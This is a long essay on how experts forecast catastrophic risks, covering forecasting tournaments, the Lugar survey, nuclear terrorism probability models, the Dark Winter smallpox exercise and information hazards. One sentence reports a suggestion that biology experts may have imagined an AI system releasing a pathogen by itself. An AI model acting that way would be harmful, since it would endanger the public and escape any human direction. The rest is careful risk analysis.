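The institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate groups to debate, and later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organisers offered money for persuading others.

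The table gives the median estimate of the chance that a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. In each row on a single cause, the experts are specialists in that field.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| AI | 2% | 12% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% |

The organisers couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded those who best predicted what other participants would say. Hadshar reports that people who were good at this gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth (only five people) gave 3% for an AI catastrophe, compared with 12% for the whole group. There is little evidence that people who can guess their colleagues' opinions can also foresee the distant future, so this is weak reason to favour the lower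 figures. The superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another, which may only reflect that they are a small community who have often discussed forecasts together.

The expert figures for pathogens are the least well supported. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, says that only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Only seven of the 14 answered the closing survey. The experts' 3% is the median of those seven answers, so it is one person's estimate. The organisers also kept these questions out of the debates because they feared that written arguments would spread dangerous ideas, so participants never had to defend their answers.

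Participants did debate a less severe event, in which a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. For natural pathogens, most teams started from the historical record and put the yearly chance at about 0.3%, which implies 20% to 24% by 2100. The superforecasters ended at 3.6% and the biology experts at 8.1%, mostly because they thought modern medicine and public health had made such a pandemic less likely. These forecasts therefore depended more on the participants' opinion of how much medicine helps than on the historical rate.

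The biology experts gave about a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity. Yet their median forecast was zero biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050. Both answers could be reasonable if the experts expected the danger to come after 2050 or from accidents. Williams suggests they may also have been thinking of an AI system that releases a pathogen by itself. Or, Williams suggests, people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes.

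### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, experts and superforecasters still disagreed nearly as much as before. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if people had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

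The format may also have been to blame. One participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the discussion was no longer fresh. Another thought the written comment threads were unsuited to such complicated questions.

A reader also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on catastrophic risks. People who already took such risks seriously were probably more willing to spend months discussing them, which would raise the experts' median.

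Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear war and disease. These risks share little evidence, so part of each estimate probably reflects how dangerous the participant thinks the world is in general.

### The 2025 survey of biological risk

The institute recruited more biologists for a later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading generalist forecasters, about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The generalists gave similar answers.

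The experts also estimated the yearly risk if AI let half of non-experts complete a difficult laboratory task. They put it at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

The 0.3% and 1.5% estimates use a threshold of 100,000 deaths, which is far below a tenth of humanity. If the yearly chance stayed at 0.3%, the expected number of such epidemics by 2100 would be about 0.22. About one in 28 of them would have to kill a tenth of humanity to match the superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens in the tournament, and one in seven to match the experts' figure. Even among epidemics that kill a *million* people, the historical curves imply that only 1.4% to 10% grow that large. The figures don't contradict each other, because different people answered the two surveys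 and the yearly risk may rise. But anyone who relies on the experts' 3% should be able to explain why so many of these epidemics would grow so large.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own answers, that should have raised the risk for 2028 to about 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts for another study, their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The later question also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage, which should, if anything, have raised the estimate. The second group may not have known about o3's result. People may also expect more from an impressive new ability when they imagine it than once it exists.

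### The Lugar survey, twenty years on

Ten-year forecasts made in 2005 can now be checked, unlike forecasts for 2100. The American senator Richard Lugar sent questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 experts, of whom 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that, on average, they gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, 33% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 31% for a chemical one, and 40% for a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material over much of a city. Lugar put the risk of at least one such attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten, but didn't explain how he got those figures.

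*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks has happened and calls the experts' predictive ability poor. Part of its case is too harsh, because it compares the chance of no attack with the share of experts who answered exactly zero. An expert who said 5% was not wrong just because nothing happened. Even if the chance of a nuclear attack really was 29%, the world had a 71% chance of avoiding one. The combined figure of 70% is harder to defend. If it was right, there was a 30% chance of ten years without any attack, and only a 9% chance of twenty years at the same rate.

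Another of Lugar's questions gives a clearer test because the answer is a count. The experts predicted how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and their median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Since then only North Korea has done so, in 2006. The five-year forecasts were therefore about right, but 60 of the 63 people who answered for twenty years expected at least two new nuclear states. Lugar had described the five- and ten-year answers as extremely consistent, yet wide agreement among the experts didn't make their longer forecasts accurate.

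Some individual forecasts from the period were even higher. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, adding that it could be 10% (Arms Control Wonk, 2007). If the chance had stayed at 20% a year, the world would have had about a 1.4% chance of reaching 2026 without one, or about 14% if it had stayed at 10%.

The answers to the Lugar survey also varied widely. Booker and colleagues calculated that the type of weapon and the length of time explained only 8% of the variation. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the experts. About 12% of the answers were between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each neighbouring band. Booker and colleagues infer that many experts answered 50%, which people often say when they have no idea.

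The journalist Carl Bialik argued at the time that arms experts tend to overstate risk because doing so makes their expertise more valuable, and that politicians commission such surveys to raise the alarm. Lugar did want to draw more attention to the subject, but he also warned that the survey was not "a scientific poll of the entire national security community".

Many people who cited Lugar's survey ignored the warning. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) collected examples in an appendix. One headline gave a 70% chance of a "nuclear terrorist act", although the 70% also covered chemical and biological attacks. An academic paper applied the 29% to an attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about an attack anywhere in the world. A government library's blog reported probabilities of 30% to 40% as a 30% to 40% *increase* in likelihood.

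### More recent tests

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the institute reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate and that both did much better than educated members of the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports combining forecasts.

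However, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. This is a problem for any test of forecasts about disasters, because someone who always answers "no" will have an excellent score until the first disaster.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across all participants, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk. The AI experts' greater accuracy on AI progress is therefore little reason to prefer their 12% estimate for an AI catastrophe to the superforecasters' 2%.

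The institute also tested forecasts of the Active Site trial, which measured whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The superforecasters' median forecasts were 8% success without AI and 16% with it. The virologists expected 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

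The virologists may have made the same mistake as the former Soviet weapons scientist who thought a task was easy until he went through it stage by stage. But they were not clearly worse than the superforecasters at predicting what AI would add. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, and the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. The trial found no gain. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant at the 5% level.

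Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters had learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. In the original survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, so their view of the danger wasn't very different from the group's.

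### Are these numbers better than nothing?

People who use these forecasts usually admit that the forecasts have weaknesses. *The Returns to Science* treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe but adds that the tournament's forecasts may be wrong. In 2005 George Willcoxon and colleagues used Lugar's figures to estimate the benefits of preventing nuclear terrorism. They wrote that the available probabilities had significant and perhaps fatal shortcomings, but that a little information was better than none.

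A government has to divide its budget, and an official who refuses to use numbers will still act on a private guess about the risk. Publishing a probability at least lets other people see the guess and argue with it. Forecasters in the tournament also gave reasons, so readers can see, for example, that a forecast of natural pandemics depends on an opinion about medicine.

Sceptics can reply that a good record on short-term questions is little evidence of accuracy about events that have never happened. Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events. By the rule of three, an analyst would need about 300 independent forecasts of 1%, with none of the events happening, to show that the forecasts should have been lower, and no one will ever have that many resolved forecasts about the death of a tenth of humanity.

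The institute hoped to get round this by finding short-term questions whose answers would show who was right about the long term. But on many of the questions it chose, the most and least worried participants expected the same results by 2030, so those results, if they come about, will not be evidence for either side.

The sceptics are right to doubt the forecasts' accuracy. Forecasts can be the best summary available and still be poor, and nothing in the record shows that anyone can tell a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance. That is a reason not to rely on the exact number, but some decisions don't need one. An 8% chance that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it, and so would a 4% chance.

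In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation* (2014), Morgan advises asking experts only after consulting the best available research, and only when that research leaves too much uncertainty for a decision that can't wait. He also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. Showing that an expert was mistaken takes new evidence, such as a laboratory trial or a better fire model, because another survey only adds opinions. Surveys also can't settle fine distinctions. If an AI company set its limit at a yearly risk of 0.25%, the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% after the Active Site trial would determine whether it restricted or released a model, even though half of the original answers lay outside a 200-fold range.

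## Which reasoning errors make a pathway look too easy or too hard?

Surveys show how far experts disagree, but finding out who reasoned badly requires checking their arithmetic. Nuclear terrorism is a useful first example because two scholars multiplied probabilities in much the same way and reached opposite conclusions. It is not itself a route to the one-tenth threshold, since the Hiroshima bomb killed up to about 140,000 people and a tenth of humanity is nearly 6,000 times that number.

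### Twenty barriers or three stages

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, counted twenty barriers between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2009) gives the group even odds at each one, which he considers generous, and multiplies:

0.5²⁰ = 1 in 1,048,576

Kwok quotes him as accepting that getting past any single barrier may be "not impossible", but he argues that getting past a whole series of them could be nearly impossible. If the chance of getting past each of 20 barriers is one in three, the chance of getting past all of them is about one in 3.5 billion.

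Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, supposes that two groups in the world are capable of trying, and that each has a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in a given year. That makes 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5.6% chance of ending in an explosion:

chance per year = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 3.4%

chance per decade = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 ≈ 29%

Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, calls these values one plausible set and invites readers to put in their own.

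Bunn's chance of success per attempt is about 59,000 times Mueller's, mostly because Bunn divided the task into fewer steps. His model has three broad stages, and an overall chance of 5.6% implies an average of about 38% at each, which is lower than the 50% Mueller gives each of his twenty steps. To get 5.6% from twenty steps, the chance at each would have to be 87%.

Splitting a task into more steps can make it look harder than it is. If a group has a 50% chance of completing a piece of work, and an analyst splits that work into two equally hard halves, each half has about a 71% chance of success. An analyst who knows little about the halves may give each one 50%, which lowers the total to 25% even though the work is the same. Assigning 50% to each of twenty steps is a strong claim, even if it sounds neutral, because it implies a total chance of about one in a million.

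Bunn's short chain can err in the opposite direction and make a pathway look too easy. Someone who puts 40% on a large stage may be picturing only the parts that come to mind. If an analyst forgets three necessary steps, each with even odds, the estimate will be eight times too high. The former Soviet weapons scientist made this mistake when he thought a job was easy, before he went through it stage by stage.

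### Linked steps and second tries

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. A group that has got past ten barriers is no longer an average group, so its odds at the eleventh are probably better than average.

Suppose that 99 groups in a hundred have slightly less than a 50% chance of passing each of twenty barriers, and the other has a 90% chance at each. The average chance at the first barrier is still 50%. But the one good group passes all twenty about 12% of the time, so a group picked at random succeeds about once in 820 tries, over a thousand times as often as Mueller's calculation implies. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the Active Site trial, where novices finished the core sequence about five times as often as the average success rates for its parts suggested.

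Links between steps can also lower the odds of success. The police are more likely to notice a group that recruits more specialists to get past a technical barrier, and this seriously harmed the secret weapons programmes.

Mueller's calculation also assumes that one failure ends the attempt, which a reader could easily miss. If a group can try three times at each barrier, and the tries are independent, its chance at each rises from 50% to 87.5%, and its chance of passing all twenty is 0.875²⁰, or about 7%. That is slightly higher than Bunn's figure. Retries take money and time, and some failures are final because they end in arrest, so neither 7% nor one in a million is a forecast. But allowing three tries raises the result by a factor of about 70,000.

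Repeating the whole attempt matters less when each attempt has so small a chance of success. A hundred independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance, give a total chance of about one in ten thousand. With Bunn's 5.6% chance per attempt, repetition raises the risk to 29% over ten years.

Attackers also change their plans. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that the detectors had roughly no overall effect. They criticize models of nuclear terrorism for treating the attacker's choices as fixed inputs, as the National Research Council criticized the government's bioterrorism tree in 2008. Adaptation can also lower the risk of the attack under study. Bunn points out that groups may turn to other plans if they think their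 prospects are poor enough.

### What the nuclear terrorism numbers rest on

Little evidence supports Bunn's inputs. Downes and Hobbs note that he based one of his success rates, 20%, on two groups that had both failed. Two failures are compatible with any success rate up to 78%, by the same kind of calculation as the rule of three. The number of attempts is also a guess. Bunn knew of three to six in fifteen years, or 0.2 to 0.4 a year, and raised this to 0.6 in case others had gone undetected. With only the known attempts, his risk per decade would be between 11% and 21%. Halving two of the success rates instead gives 8%.

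Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack in the twenty years since Bunn wrote. Going that long without an attack had a 50% chance at Bunn's estimate of 3.4% a year, and was practically certain on Mueller's figures. The absence of attacks therefore favours Mueller by about two to one, which is very little compared with the 59,000-fold difference between their figures for each attempt.

Some people were more pessimistic than Bunn. Graham Allison, also of Harvard, wrote that "on the current course, nuclear terrorism is inevitable" (quoted in Townhall, 2011). The investor Warren Buffett also thought an attack virtually inevitable, reasoning that a 10% chance each year for 50 years makes one almost certain (NDU Press, 2018). The arithmetic is right (99.5%), but the conclusion depends on the yearly chance staying at 10% for half a century. Between 2010 and 2016 alone, governments spent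 billions of dollars on securing nuclear material.

Downes and Hobbs think that no estimate of the probability of nuclear terrorism means much. They say that expert estimates of the yearly chance run from one in three billion, which they attribute to Mueller, to more than one in two, which they attribute to Allison. These figures are in different units, because Mueller calculates a chance per attempt, while Bunn cites the same book by Allison for a chance per decade. Even odds over a decade are about 7% a year. Assuming one attempt a year, the corrected estimates still differ by a factor of more than a hundred million, which supports their point. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning one for which the relevant data are so scarce that expertise can't make up for it, and compare it to an alien invasion. They think models are useful for locating disagreements but shouldn't be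 read as predictions.

An official who takes this advice about reading models still has to decide what to spend. Bunn puts the cost of one attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1% chance per decade means an expected loss of $40 billion. If there are six attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the expected loss is $24 million. A budget that makes sense for the first estimate would be far too large for the second, so it is worth finding out which assumptions cause the difference, even if nobody can say which estimate is right.

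### When the argument itself may be wrong

One-in-a-million estimates have another weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability *if the argument is sound*. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

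The upright bar means "given that". A report supplies only P(X|A), and readers tend to treat it as P(X).

In their example, a careful report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and that even then the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

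The result is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the report would almost certainly have been mistaken.

The second term depends on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest part to estimate. Their figure of one in a thousand is only an illustration. If the flaw is a rounding error and the true risk is two in a billion, the reader's answer hardly changes. A critic therefore has to explain how this particular argument could be wrong and how likely the catastrophe would then be, not just point out that any argument might be wrong.

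Ord and colleagues sort an argument's possible flaws into three kinds: those in the background theory, those in the model that applies the theory to the case, and those in the calculations. Castle Bravo's designers made the second kind of error when they left out a reaction. Because all three parts have to be right, an argument whose parts are each 99% reliable is only about 97% reliable.

The evidence on how often scientists make mistakes is patchy, but it doesn't support great confidence in their results. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from two top journals, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have every reason to be careful.

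Bunn's article contains an error of this kind. He imagines a policy that removes a fifth of the terrorist groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed, and says it would cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. But this policy multiplies the expected number of attacks by 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, so it would only roughly halve the risk, to about 15%. Bunn seems to have used the yearly figure of 3.4% where he needed the 5.6% per attempt.

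According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told a conference in Oxford that the chance of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, causing a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Winning a one-in-ten-million lottery five times in a row is more than a hundred thousand times as likely. Mangano's figure may accurately reflect what the theory implies, but nobody should be that confident, because no human argument is reliable enough to have a chance of error below 10⁻⁴⁰.

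Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about the argument behind a near-zero estimate tends to raise the estimate rather than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. They add that independent arguments can reduce this doubt, even if they can't remove it. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

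The formula raises Mueller's estimate far more than it lowers Bunn's. Suppose a reader is 95% confident that Mueller's reasoning is sound, and thinks Bunn's 5.6% is about right if it isn't. The chance per attempt is then 0.05 × 5.6%, or 0.28%, which is nearly 3,000 times Mueller's answer. If the reader instead has 95% confidence in Bunn's reasoning and uses Mueller's figure as the alternative, 5.6% falls only to 5.3%. An argument for a small probability therefore has to be far more reliable than an argument for a moderate one. This makes it hard to show that anything is extremely unlikely, and it gives an unfair advantage to anyone who can get readers to take a large number even slightly seriously.

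### Stacking worst cases in Dark Winter

In June 2001, former senior American officials took part in an exercise called Dark Winter, in which they played members of the National Security Council during a fictional smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* reports that the scenario led to as many as three million infections and a million deaths.

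These totals depended on the assumption that each infected person would infect ten others, and that each of those would infect ten more. Michael Lane, who once ran the smallpox eradication programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Scientific American that a patient rarely infected more than two or three people, if any. He also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that the sick would not be effectively isolated.

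The organisers had reasons for their figure. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* says that victims in past European outbreaks could infect 10 to 20 others, and that the disease had never struck a population so dense, mobile and unvaccinated. Mitigation Journal (2006) quotes the organisers as saying that a lower rate would have been "unreasonably optimistic" and therefore "irresponsible".

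Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues (2006), in *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, later reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The first case in each outbreak infected between 0 and 38 people, with a median of 2, and infected 3 or fewer in more than two-thirds of the outbreaks. In outbreaks that spread mainly inside hospitals, the median was 12. The organisers' figure of ten was therefore within the historical range, but they treated a number from the high end of that range as typical.

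The early rate of spread is a poor guide to the later rate because people react to an outbreak. One outbreak in the review began at a rate of 11 new cases per case and ended after three generations with 134 cases. Had that rate held, a single first case would have led to a total of about 1,460 over the same three generations.

Small differences in the assumed rate of transmission compound into very large differences in the number of cases. After four generations, one case leads to 81 new ones if each person infects three others, and to 10,000 if each infects ten. In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) found that the assumed rate mattered more than anything else in their model. Without countermeasures, doubling it raised the number of cases after a year more than a hundredfold. They chose a rate of 3, which they described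 as notably higher than most historical averages.

The high rate came on top of other unfavourable assumptions, including a shortage of vaccine. Each may have been defensible. But if five unrelated assumptions each have a one-in-ten chance of turning out that badly, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. The true chance is higher because some bad outcomes go together. A late diagnosis, for example, also means more infections. Combining worst cases is right in a bounding calculation, but even there a high total means only that the analyst has failed to rule the disaster out.

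In *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, an anthropologist's study of the Dark Winter smallpox exercise, Barrett (2006) argues that the exercise's key assumptions came largely from a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, the largest in post-war Europe. Kosovo had 71% of the cases but only 5% of the country's population. It had few clinics, and up to 30% of its people had never been vaccinated, so the size of the outbreak reflected neglect as well as the disease. To address the worry about unvaccinated populations, Barrett cites an outbreak among unvaccinated people in Nigeria in which smallpox spread only modestly.

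Dark Winter's organisers describe it as a training exercise with fictional inputs. A worst case is reasonable for testing whether officials can cope under pressure, but people made the mistake of using this one as a forecast. Scientific American says the government's plan to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people rested partly on mock scenarios and models. Lane wanted to start by vaccinating about 40,000.

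Exercises can also use assumptions that are too mild. Event 201, an exercise about an invented coronavirus, took place in October 2019, just before COVID-19. Nautilus reports that its model used a rate of 1.7 new infections for each infected person, while early estimates for the real virus were 2 to 2.5. The model also used a death rate of 10% of patients, which was far too high for COVID-19. The exercise's director said the model was crude and existed only to "tee up some discussion".

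### "It cannot be ruled out" and "it has never happened"

Saying that a catastrophe can't be ruled out means that nobody has shown its probability to be zero. This is true of both a one-in-ten risk and a one-in-a-trillion risk, so the phrase doesn't help anyone distinguish between them. It describes the limits of the evidence, and it misleads readers when a writer offers it as a reason for worry.

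Still, failing to rule something out can justify a closer look if enough is at stake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this principle with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning, but NASA had to decide whether to launch, and only rough expert judgement was available to guide that decision.

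The usual objection is known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high, a person can demand almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The reply works only if people have good reasons for those claims, since a mugger can claim a 10% chance as easily as a tiny one. A warning is worth investigating when there is a specific reason to believe it, such as the engineers' knowledge of the shuttle.

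A related mistake is to assume that people will do something because they can. According to the Cato Institute, John Kennedy thought there might be "ten, fifteen, twenty" nuclear-armed countries by 1964, but there were only five. Dozens of countries had the technical ability to build the weapons, but most decided they didn't want them.

How strongly the fact that something has never happened suggests that it is hard depends on how often people have tried it. If a thousand capable groups had made serious attempts and failed, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 0.3%. If nobody has tried, the lack of a precedent is almost no evidence of difficulty, though it may suggest that few people want to do it. The record also loses its value when conditions change, as they had by August 1945, when a bomb destroyed a city for the first time.

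Failures at easier tasks can be more informative. A Townhall columnist observes that al-Qaeda had not managed a second strike on the United States after 2001, not even a shooting or a truck bomb, and asks why anyone should expect it to manage a nuclear one. That inference is fair for al-Qaeda as it was then, but it is weaker for a group that has never tried easier attacks because it was saving its effort for the hard one.

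### Is the danger of extinction by disease exaggerated?

Many of these errors come up in a dispute about biological extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic will permanently ruin humanity's prospects within a century at about one in thirty. Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that Ord's published arguments fall far short of supporting that number.

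Thorstad's post opens with Ord's remark in an interview that, as biotechnology gets cheaper, the pool of people who might include someone with the very rare wish to kill everybody could grow thousands or millions of times larger. The number of potential attempts is only one factor in the basic sum. A larger pool increases it, but doesn't mean that an attempt is likely to succeed or that a successful one would kill everyone rather than a few thousand people. The number of attempts also doesn't have to grow in proportion to the pool. In Righetti's model, AI makes eleven times as many people capable of starting an epidemic but raises the yearly chance of one only sevenfold.

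Elsewhere in the series, Thorstad argues that experts widely consider the risk of extinction from biological causes this century to be quite low. One reader replied that he had cited only a few groups of researchers, too few to support a claim about most experts. Another pointed out that one of the sceptical experts had been speaking mainly about the near future, while Ord was speaking about a century. Both replies are fair. Few biologists have given numbers in public, and the 2022 tournament's figure for engineered pathogens is the median of seven answers, so neither side can say much about what experts in general believe.

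People who think the risk is high also reply that they can't publish their best reasons, because a convincing account of how a disease might kill everyone could help someone make it happen. This constraint is real, and the tournament's organisers kept these questions out of the debates because of it. A thin public case is therefore weaker evidence against the danger than it would be in another field, but the need for secrecy isn't evidence for the danger. Readers who are told that good reasons exist can only decide whether to trust the speaker. When few people have seen an argument, few have checked it for flaws, so the probability that it is unsound (P(not A) in Ord's formula) is larger.

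The formula can also support Ord's estimate. Someone who gives his one in thirty only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero, still ends up with a risk of one in 3,000. To get much lower than that, Thorstad's readers have to be nearly certain that Ord is wrong. The weak point in this argument is the 1%. If any alarming number deserved that much credence just because somebody had proposed it, we would have to give in to every Pascal's mugger. Even a 1% chance has to be justified by evidence, and the two philosophers disagree about whether the evidence for Ord's estimate is good enough.

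Their dispute is about extinction and other permanent ruin, so a reader could accept everything Thorstad says and still think a pandemic might kill 830 million people.

### A table of errors

| Error | How it makes the pathway look | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying average odds as though the steps were unrelated | Usually too hard | Ask what the odds are for an actor who has passed all the earlier steps |
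| Splitting a task into more steps without raising the odds at each | Too hard | Merge some steps and see whether the answer changes |
| Allowing only one try or one plan | Too hard | Count retries and let the attacker choose again after each new defence |
| Leaving out steps | Too easy | Have someone with practical experience go through the work stage by stage |
| Accepting a tiny probability at face value | Too hard | Add the chance that the argument is wrong, times the risk if it is |
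| Stacking worst cases | Too easy | Put typical values back one at a time |
| Treating "it cannot be ruled out" as evidence | Too easy | Ask for a specific reason and a rough probability |
| Treating "it has never happened" as proof | Too hard | Count the serious attempts and ask what has changed since |

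## How can an assessment be checked when parts of it are secret?

Most ways of catching an error in a feasibility argument require seeing its steps and numbers. Without the list of steps, an outsider can't tell whether the analyst left one out or treated linked steps as unrelated. But a full list, with an expert's opinion of how hard each step is, could also help someone who wanted to follow the route. Analysts therefore often publish a conclusion and withhold some of the reasoning.

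### Information hazards

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable developer could work out without help, and sometimes just from proof that something can be done. An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public. Attackers have countless ways to do harm, and defenders who openly concentrate on their worst weaknesses help them find an effective one sooner.

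Removing technical details deals only with the data hazard. A report that ranked routes to mass death by how easy they were would still create an attention hazard, even if every fact in it came from a library. Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons that its enemies kept calling simple suggests that this danger is real. (If those claims were false, they fall outside Bostrom's definition, but they drew attention all the same.)

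Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires because people who notice it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, but it became a bestseller. Bostrom's paper catalogues harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it.

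### Two government assessments

A National Academies committee studied the environmental effects of nuclear war in two phases. It first used classified information to evaluate computer models of what nuclear explosions and the fires they start would put into the air. It then reviewed open research on every stage from the weapons to the effects on society.

This works well for climate and crops, which scientists can study without military secrets. It works less well for the fires, which are among the most uncertain parts of the assessment and were the subject of the classified phase. Still, outsiders can redo much of that work. The committee based its four war scenarios on available estimates of the world's stockpiles and published the scenarios for other modellers to use. The amount of burnable material in a city is not secret. Because Reisner's team had published its simulation, critics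 could object that the simulated suburb held too little fuel.

The Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism assessment was much less open. The department restricted the assessment, but the public could read a review of its methods, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Readers can check the criticisms that have held up best, about missing units and terrorists' choices, from a description of the method alone, but they would need the secret report to judge the dispute over the mathematics.

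The reviewers and the department also disagreed about when the committee received the full assessment. The committee said its final report was harsher than its interim one because it received the full assessment only after the interim report. DHS answered that, according to its security records, copies went to the committee's chair, one other member and the Academies' headquarters in October 2006, months before the interim report. Both accounts may be partly true, since most members may not have had a copy by then. If so, they formed their first opinion from briefings.

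In January 2008 the department received the committee's draft to check that it gave away no secrets. Under the department's rules, the people who had produced the technical material did the first check, and they used it to write a long rebuttal of the committee's science. Some of their points were good, but this let the department under review contest the criticism before the public could read it. The department could have given the security check to officials with no stake in the assessment.

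### The influenza papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on whether a bird flu virus could become able to spread between mammals. They argued that the results would help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in nature. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

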